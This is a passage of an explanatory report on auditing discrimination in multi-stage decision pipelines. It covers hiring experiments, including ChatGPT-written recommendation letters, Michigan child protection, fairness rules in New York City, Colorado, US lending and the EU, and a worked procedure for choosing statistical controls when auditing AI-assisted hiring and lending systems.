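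A simple calculation comes close to this result. Suppose everyone applies for eight jobs in each round, and each application succeeds or fails independently. Then 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants find a job in the first round. In the second round, 82% and 62% do, a gap of 20 points. If experience helps everyone as much as it helps Black applicants, the difference in experience accounts for 9 of those points. If experience helps everyone only as much as it helps white applicants, the difference accounts for 4. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends on which group is used to measure the benefit of experience.

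Systemic discrimination is largest in towns with a moderate number of job openings, because hardly anyone gains experience when there are very few jobs and nearly everyone does when there are very many.

The researchers chose these companies because an earlier experiment had found especially large racial gaps there, so the figures don't represent American employers in general. In that experiment, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found an average gap of 2.1 points. Despite its title, it measured what Bohren and colleagues call direct discrimination. The rates at which callbacks become offers also come from managers' estimates rather than hiring records.

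### Recommendation letters

The second field experiment concerned gender and jobs in science and engineering. Bohren and colleagues gave ChatGPT identical resumes with male or female names and asked it to write recommendation letters. One letter says that Matthew "independently spearheaded projects", while another says that Emily "reliably developed and maintained software applications". The researchers then made three sets of applications:

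| Set | Name on the application | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | Written for a man |
| B | Female | Written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Female | Written for a woman |

The researchers recruited 296 hiring managers and asked each how likely they would be to advance each of four candidates and what hourly wage they would expect to pay. To encourage honest answers, the researchers used the ratings to match managers with real job seekers.

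Comparing A with B gives direct discrimination, B with C gives systemic discrimination, and A with C gives the total. Managers rated set C about 0.29 standard deviations below set A on the chance of advancing and 0.31 below on wages, which were 21% higher for set A. Sets A and B did not differ significantly, so the letters accounted for essentially the whole gap, and an ordinary audit that gave men and women the same letter would have missed it.

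Controlling for the letters' language would also have misled an auditor. The researchers scored each letter on qualities such as leadership and ability, but adding these scores to a regression hardly reduced the gap between A and C, because the scores missed whatever the managers were responding to. An auditor could easily have attributed the remaining gap to the managers, even though the experiment shows that it came from the letters.

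The experiment is good evidence that differences in letters can produce a gap in hiring. It is weaker evidence of how often they do, because the researchers first checked that ChatGPT's letters had the gender differences they wanted to study, then asked for more in the same style. The letters also described only two sets of qualifications.

Managers may not correct such differences even if they know about them. In one lab experiment in the 2022 version, hiring managers rated Black applicants lower when their resumes showed less work experience, although the researchers had told them that earlier discrimination caused the difference. In another, participants used other people's assessments to predict how well workers had performed. They knew that the assessments were based on biased information and that the workers had been assigned to groups at random, but they made no significant adjustment.

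### Child protection

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) uses the way Michigan assigns its child protection cases to measure discrimination, because researchers can't send fictitious children through an agency. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the state's hotline, a screener decides whether to order an investigation. If the screener orders one, an investigator visits the family and decides whether to place the child in foster care.

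The study covers more than 200,000 reports from 2008 to 2019. It compares children with the same potential for future maltreatment, defined as whether they would be the subject of another investigation within six months if they stayed at home. Nobody can observe this for children in foster care, which is the selective labels problem again.

The hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices assign investigators in rotation, so both assignments are close to random. Baron and colleagues can therefore apply the method from the New York bail studies to each stage. They use screeners whose calls rarely lead to foster care to estimate the average risk for each race among all reported children, because nearly all the children in those calls stay at home. They use investigators who rarely place a child in foster care to estimate the average risk among the children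 whom screeners sent on.

The estimated total number of at-risk children, minus the cases recorded among children who stayed at home, gives the number of at-risk children in foster care. Dividing that number by the total gives their placement rate. This requires less extrapolation than in the bail studies, because foster care is rare and some screeners and investigators leave nearly every child at home.

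Among children with the same potential for maltreatment, Baron and colleagues found:

| | Extra rate for Black children | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Screener orders an investigation | 5 points | 8% |
| Investigator places an investigated child | 1.7 points | 50% |
| Call ends in foster care | 1.1 points | 55% |

The last gap comes from both stages. At each level of risk:

gap in placements = (screener gap) × (placement rate of investigated Black children) + (investigator gap) × (investigation rate of white children)

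The figures in the table imply that screeners send on about 62.5% of calls about white children and 67.5% of calls about Black children, and that investigators place about 3.4% and 5.1% of those children. The screeners' part of the gap is the difference in their rates times the placement rate for Black children, 0.05 × 5.1%, or about 0.26 percentage points. The total gap from these averages is 1.3 points, slightly more than the study's 1.1 because the averages ignore differences between levels of risk. The screeners' share is 19%, or 13% in the other order, which uses the placement rate for white children. Baron and colleagues report the same range.

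An audit of investigators alone would have started with the investigated children, much as an audit of police searches starts with the people whom officers stopped. It could have found the 1.7-point gap, but not that screeners had sent additional Black children to investigators. Ordinary statistical controls would also have made that gap look smaller, at about 1 point.

The gap was concentrated among children who would have suffered further maltreatment if left at home. In that group, 8.5% of Black children and 4.5% of white children went into foster care. Among other children, the gap was small and not statistically significant. Earlier research in Michigan found that children at risk did better in foster care, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the agency removes too many Black children. Baron and colleagues suggest that it may be leaving too many white children in danger. Investigators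 were less likely to remove at-risk children of their own race, and most investigators were white.

The measure of maltreatment also depends partly on the system under study, because it uses new investigations, which require someone to call the hotline and a screener to send the call on. If both happen more readily for Black families, some Black children whom the study counts as at risk are safer than the white children it compares them with, and the true unwarranted disparity is larger than the study's estimate. Other measures gave similar results, but several also rely on later contact with the agency. The study does not measure any bias among the teachers, police officers and others who make the calls.

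### Algorithms that inherit earlier discrimination

A follow-up paper, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), examines how an algorithm could remove the disparity. The algorithm would recommend foster care for every investigated child whose predicted risk is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold for white children by about 4% would remove the unwarranted disparity at the investigation stage, but not in the whole system, because screeners would still send on more calls about Black children. Lowering it by another 2% would remove the remaining disparity.

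The earlier averages show why. If investigators placed 5.1% of the investigated children of each race in foster care, 3.4% of calls about Black children would still end in placement, compared with 3.2% of calls about white children. To close that gap, investigators would have to place about 5.5% of the investigated white children.

Setting thresholds by race would equalize the rates, but it would not undo the screeners' decisions. If a screener wrongly dismissed a call about a white child, that child would still get no investigation, while another white child would become more likely to go into foster care. Fixing the screening would be more direct. Thresholds that differ by race would also expose an American agency to claims of disparate treatment.

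The follow-up found that investigators usually recorded each child's race themselves, so they influenced even the protected attribute in the file. School records of self-reported race disagreed with the investigators' records for about 9% of white children and 11% of Black children. Many of these children appeared in the agency's data as multiracial or "other", so a study that compared only Black and white children would drop them. The researchers estimate that these differences in recorded race hid about 24% of the unwarranted disparity in investigators' decisions.

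### Fair stages and unfair results

Computer scientists have asked when a series of fair decisions gives a fair result. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, use equal opportunity as their standard, which requires qualified people in both groups to have the same chance of success. Suppose an employer interviews qualified people from B at (1 + ε) times the rate for A, then hires qualified interviewees from B at (1 + δ) times the rate for A. Overall, B's qualified applicants succeed at this multiple of A's rate:

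(1 + ε) × (1 + δ)

If both stages are fair, ε and δ are zero and the result is fair. The result can also be fair if a preference at one stage offsets a penalty at the other. In their example, an employer interviews 20 of 100 equally qualified applicants and hires two. Ten of the applicants belong to a minority, so the expected number of minority hires under equal treatment is 0.2. Tripling minority applicants' chances relative to other applicants at either the interview or the hiring stage raises this number to 0.5.

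The formula works only if "qualified" means qualified for the final job at both stages. Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job well. In group A, 80 of them have a good resume, but in group B only 50 do, because fewer people in B had help writing one. A recruiter interviews everyone with a good resume, and a manager hires every interviewee who could do the job. The recruiter treats people with equal resumes the same, and the manager does the same for equally able interviewees, but the company still hires 80 of the able people in A and only 50 in B.

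The second stage must also be fair among the people who passed the first. Suppose two tests each pass half of the qualified applicants in each group. In group A, the same people pass both tests, while in group B the results are unrelated. Each test looks fair if an auditor checks it on all the applicants, but 50% of the qualified applicants in group A pass both tests, compared with only 25% in group B.

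Groups can also have unequal results at individual stages but nearly equal results overall. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those whom employers hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shortlisting rates of men and women differed sharply for some kinds of jobs. The ratio between the rates was 0.79 for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs, and auditors often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The audit argues that AI-assisted decisions usually contain such hidden gaps, though results from one agency can't establish that.

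## How should an audit of an AI decision pipeline choose and report its controls?

The law rarely specifies which variables an auditor may control for. As of December 2026, New York City's rule for hiring tools uses no controls, and Colorado has drafted a list of controls for insurers but hasn't adopted it. Lending and European rules leave the choice largely open. A company can therefore pass some reviews by controlling for its own system's score.

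### What the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates the share of each sex, race and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. If the tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is about 0.85. The formula has no control variables, so an employer can't remove a gap by controlling for the tool's score. But the rule sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can still comply.

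For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 people from each of groups A and B apply, and 520 from A and 480 from B score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. But if the top tier has 100 people from A and 50 from B, and a recruiter considers only that tier, applicants from B are half as likely to be considered.

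The audit data may also leave out anyone an earlier filter removed, because they come from people the tool assessed. The law doesn't apply if the employer gives the score no more weight than another criterion, such as an interview, and doesn't use it to overrule other conclusions.

*Applied and Filtered* cites a study in which Wright and colleagues found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. Of the posted audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.80. Employers with worse ratios may have chosen not to publish, so the 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

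Colorado's approach is closer to a conventional regression. The Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 draft, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would make life insurers estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then test whether race predicts approval. An insurer could control only for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use. It couldn't control for a risk score built from outside data such as credit history, even if another company had made the score.

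If a group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by at least five percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would run two more regressions with every variable it used, including its scores, one with race and one without. If adding race changed the coefficient of any outside-data variable, the regulator would treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory.

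This second test can locate the problem in the wrong part of the system. If the grade is treated as an insurer's risk score, the 12-point gap under the loan officer who follows the grade triggers the second test. But the grade's coefficient in a logistic regression is 2.77 with or without group, so the insurer would pass even though the whole gap comes through the grade. With the officer who approves 80% of High applicants in A but only 70% in B, adding group changes the grade's coefficient from 2.55 to 2.50, so the grade fails the test only because the officer discriminates.

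The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) warned Colorado that adding variables to a regression often changes the other coefficients. In real data, those coefficients nearly always change a little, so almost any insurer that reached the second test would fail it if the draft were applied literally.

Colorado still has no testing rule. Until it adopts one, a bulletin reissued on June 10, 2026 excuses life, auto and health insurers from describing such tests in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. These insurers must still follow the state's governance rules for outside data and models, which Colorado extended to auto and health insurers in 2025.

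In American lending, how an audit should choose and report its controls depends on the legal claim. Federal agencies had begun to abandon disparate-impact enforcement before the CFPB's new rule took effect in July 2026. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give it low priority. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending exams, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

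A lender whose officers follow the grade would probably pass a review for intentional discrimination, especially if the review controls for the grade. But passing wouldn't rebut a claim that the grade itself has a disparate impact. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Lawsuits could also restore such claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes one in Washington, in addition to the Massachusetts case that Rouzer announced.

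The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for hiring and for judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must check their data for possible biases, take steps to prevent and reduce them, and monitor their systems after release. An amendment agreed in May 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. The Act doesn't specify a fairness statistic or which controls are permitted, so it doesn't clearly stop a provider from reporting only the gap among people with equal scores. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, observe that laws like these give little guidance on how to judge an audit's evidence.

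| Rules | Permitted controls | Could a company pass by controlling for its own score? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | None | No, but there is no pass mark |
| Colorado, 2023 draft for life insurers | Policy type, coverage, age, gender, tobacco use | No in the first test; possibly in the second |
| Colorado, currently | Not specified | There is no required test to pass |
| American lending, disparate treatment | Not specified | Probably |
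| American lending, disparate impact where it still applies | Depends on the practice in dispute | No, if the score is in dispute |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Not specified | Nothing clearly prevents it |

### An audit with missing records

*Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026, audits a Barcelona employment agency and shows how much information an auditor may lack even when the institution cooperates. The audit covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform.

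| Stage | Who or what acts | What the auditors could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancy | Employer | Any review of the job requirements |
| Assignment | Agency | How analysts' decisions compare |
| Search terms | Analyst | The terms used |
| Search | TalentClue | The matching logic, and whether analysts filtered by sex or age |
| Results | TalentClue | Who was left out |
| Shortlist | Analyst | Reasons for including or excluding anyone |
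| Hiring | Employer | Systematic data on outcomes |

Based on women's shares of the people registered and the people hired, women were hired at about 0.93 times the rate of men, so an audit of that ratio alone would probably have found nothing wrong. The figure is uncertain because the agency doesn't systematically collect outcomes after shortlisting.

The gaps were larger elsewhere. On average, the platform and analysts matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries €1,147 lower than men's, and women's matches paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. The overall gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so the timing of the audit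 also mattered.

The shortlisting ratios just below 0.80 for mid-salary and full-time jobs are hard to interpret because the auditors stratified by the vacancy's salary and contract type, and the system partly determines which vacancies each candidate is matched to. If the matching held women to a higher standard for better-paid jobs, the women matched to those jobs would tend to be stronger candidates than the men, and the ratio would understate unfair treatment in shortlisting.

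The auditors had no data on qualifications, skills or experience, so they couldn't compare similar candidates. They also couldn't tell whether a gap came from the candidate pool, the platform or the analysts, so they present the gaps as differences in outcomes without attributing them to any one part of the system.

The audit also reports that 24% of records had no gender. Among mid-salary jobs, analysts shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. Suppose 24% of those records also lack a gender, and half of them belong to women. The gap would disappear only if the unlabelled women had a shortlisting rate 6.4 points higher than the unlabelled men, which seems unlikely when the rates are this low. (The audit also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which would leave only about 3% unlabelled. The 24% may refer to people instead of pairings.)

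### Pipelines with several models

A pipeline can use AI at several stages. For example, one model might condense each resume, another might score the summaries and sort candidates into tiers, and a recruiter or AI agent might then consider only the top tier. *PopResume* tested language models as scorers, but the other steps also produce variables that an auditor might control for by mistake.

The summary is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the first model tends to leave leadership experience out of women's summaries. An auditor who rates candidates' qualifications from the summaries will find that men and women with equal ratings get equal scores, even though the women were more experienced. She needs to rate the original resumes instead. A second language model's ratings of those resumes may not be independent, since it could make the same errors as the model under audit.

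Tiers can cause the same problem in public services. *Applied and Filtered* describes an Austrian employment service algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, using variables that included gender and care obligations. An audit comparing how men and women in the same tier were treated would have controlled for a variable based partly on gender.

An auditor who receives only the files that reached the final decision has already conditioned on the tier. In the example with 100 top-tier candidates from A and 50 from B, a recruiter who interviews 20% of these candidates from each group would look fair in those files. But 2% of all of A's applicants get an interview, compared with 1% of B's.

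### A procedure for choosing controls

An auditor can avoid most of these errors by working in this order:

1. List every variable in the file, with the component that produced it and the time.
2. State which decision is under audit and who counts as comparable, before looking at outcomes.
3. Report the total disparity, with group sizes and the number of people whose group is unknown.
4. Report how many people from each group enter and pass each stage.
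5. Control for a system-generated variable only when auditing a later step, and limit the finding to that step.
6. Test that variable against a measure the system didn't produce.
7. Re-run the pipeline with the variable replaced.
8. Report the gap under each set of controls that someone could reasonably defend.

The second step keeps the auditor or the company from choosing the comparison that gives the answer they prefer. Jafta and colleagues recommend the same step for audits that involve location. They point out that location can be a fair factor in flood insurance, where it reflects physical risk, but an unfair one in a credit score that penalizes people for living in a poor neighborhood. Outcome data can't show which regional differences are legitimate, so a regulator has to decide in advance.

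The auditor should be just as careful with cutoffs such as a ratio of 0.80 or a gap of five points. Jafta and colleagues tested their own measure of disparity on simulated cities. A cutoff borrowed from one population wrongly flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems in another. Setting the cutoff separately for each population reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.2%, close to the intended 5%. It also reduced the share of unfair systems detected from 27.4% to 22.4%. The results don't directly apply to impact ratios, but they are a good reason not to rely on one cutoff everywhere.

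Small groups need separate treatment because one person can noticeably change the result. In one of the New York rule's own examples, 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.33. One more woman above the median would raise it to 0.44. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and show the smallest disparity an audit could detect. For a group of a dozen people, reporting "no gap larger than 20 points" is more useful than reporting "no gap".

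Ferrara also proposes a test for rankings whose formula is secret. It checks whether the ranking still depends on the protected attribute after accounting for the observed features. If those features include the system's own summary or tier, the test can hide a disparity just as a regression would.

### The procedure applied to the loan example

Suppose the lender now uses a language model to summarize each application before the scoring model grades it. The loan officer still follows the grade. The auditor begins with a list of variables:

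| Variable | Produced by | When | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | Other lenders | Before the application | Possible control |
| Summary | Lender's language model | On arrival | Control only when auditing later steps |
| Grade | Lender's scoring model | After the summary | Control only when auditing the officer |
| Approval | Loan officer | After the grade | Outcome |
| Repayment | Borrower | After the loan | Outside measure, available only for approved applicants |

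She decides to ask whether the lender's whole system treats equally reliable applicants equally, and whether the officer treats equal grades equally. Then she calculates:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 53% | 41% |
| Graded High | 55% | 35% |
| Approved, among High | 80% | 80% |
| Approved, among Low | 20% | 20% |
| Repaid, among approved High | 82% | 86% |
| Repaid, among approved Low | 11% | 31% |

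The total disparity is 12 points, and the impact ratio is 0.77. The officer adds nothing to the gap. The repayment figures show that the model grades B's applicants lower than their reliability warrants. Because this officer's decisions within a grade are unrelated to reliability, the same repayment rates hold for all applicants. Half of each group would therefore repay, so a difference in reliability doesn't explain the 12-point disparity.

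To find the source, she re-runs the lender's models on B's 1,000 files. Suppose the number of High grades rises from 350 to 450 when she changes the names and addresses that the language model sees, to 430 when she instead changes only the zip codes that go to the scoring model, and to 550 when she changes both. Each extra High raises the expected number of approvals by 0.6 if the officer treats the new grades like the old ones.

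The language model therefore accounts for 6 of the 12 points if she changes its input first, or 7.2 if she changes it second. The scoring model's use of zip codes accounts for the remaining 6 or 4.8 points. She should report the results for both orders.

Her report can then show how the answer depends on the controls:

| Controls | Gap | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 points | All applicants |
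| Grade | 0 | The officer's treatment of equal grades |
| Reliability | 12 points (18 among strong applicants, 6 among weak) | The whole system's treatment of equally reliable people |
| Grade and reliability | 0 | The officer again |

The procedure also protects the fair reviewer who never looks at the grade. Changing the grades on copies of his files doesn't change his decisions, so the auditor would report that the grade disadvantages B but has no effect on approvals. If she only controlled for the grade, she would wrongly conclude that he favors B.

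### Costs and missing information

Outside measures can be expensive. If the officer approved no applicants with a Low grade, the auditor would have no repayment data on them. The lender could approve a random sample of them, but the auditor would need about 65 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between repayment rates of 11% and 31%. About 100 of these 130 borrowers would default. A large bank might accept that cost, but a small one probably wouldn't.

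In hiring, the best available measure may be a supervisor's review, which can be biased too. An employer also doesn't learn how rejected candidates would have performed. The auditor can compare several imperfect measures, such as sales figures, reviews by different supervisors and how long people stay, and report whether they agree. If she has no outside measure, she can report the total disparity and the pass rates, but not what share of the disparity is justified.

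Protected attributes are also often missing. New York requires employers to publish how many people they left out of the audit because their sex or race was unknown. Colorado's draft would estimate race where it is missing, but the American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that the choice of census data or of the method for assigning people to groups can change the conclusion.

Errors in these estimates can hide a gap. Suppose two groups are the same size, the method classifies 85% of each correctly, and its errors are unrelated to approval. The measured gap will be 70% of the true one, so a true gap of 7 points will appear as 4.9, below Colorado's five-point threshold. If the errors are related to income or neighborhood, the measured gap may be too large instead. Self-reported data for even a small sample would let the auditor check the estimates.

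The re-runs require access that many companies don't give. In Barcelona, the vendor withheld its matching logic and test results even from the agency. *Applied and Filtered* recommends that public agencies make this access a condition of purchase. For the procedure above, agencies would need to keep records of each stage's inputs and outputs, the model version and any human override, including records for people the system rejected. They would have to protect these records carefully because they contain a lot of personal information.

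Without such records, an auditor may still be able to submit test files and compare the results. This comparison can show how the current model responds to a name or zip code, but not how the system treated past applicants. *Testing discrimination in practice* also warns against treating any passed test as a certificate of fairness.

### The case for controlling for the score

Companies can reasonably argue for controlling for their own scores, because candidates differ in ability and borrowers in risk, and a company may measure these differences better than an outside auditor could. Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B would repay, and a lender approves exactly those people. Its impact ratio is 0.75, below the usual warning level, although it has made no errors. A lender that approved people at random would get a ratio of about 1. Regulators who looked only at this ratio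 could push companies toward less accurate decisions.

This is a good argument against relying on the total disparity alone, but it doesn't justify controlling for the score. In this example, the auditor could compare applicants who were equally likely to repay, and she would find no gap. The score is accurate, so an equally accurate outside measure would explain the gap too.

Choosing controls is harder when the company has information that no outside measure captures. A rough outside measure, such as years of experience for a job that depends on skill, can leave part of a legitimate gap unexplained. The company could fairly object if the auditor called the remainder discrimination, and could support its objection by showing that people from different groups with equal scores later performed equally well. If they did, the auditor should report that result alongside the gap and check whether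 the score ignores information that would help identify good candidates in the disadvantaged group.

Some of the controls companies want are also better than a score. The American Academy of Actuaries questioned why Colorado's draft left out health history, which clearly matters for life insurance. An insurer's own risk score may combine that history with credit data and other factors whose relevance is disputed. The insurer could therefore ask to control for health history directly, and the auditor could report the gap with and without that control.

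Even experts can be unsure what a control contains. When a life insurers' trade association proposed its own version of the Colorado test, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) asked whether "model outcome" meant the algorithm's result, and noted that it might already include the control variables. A list of what produced each variable would have answered the question.

Companies usually hold the evidence that could validate their scores, so auditors can reasonably expect them to provide it before treating a score as a justification. The lender in the loan example couldn't provide such evidence, because B's Low applicants repay nearly three times as often as A's.
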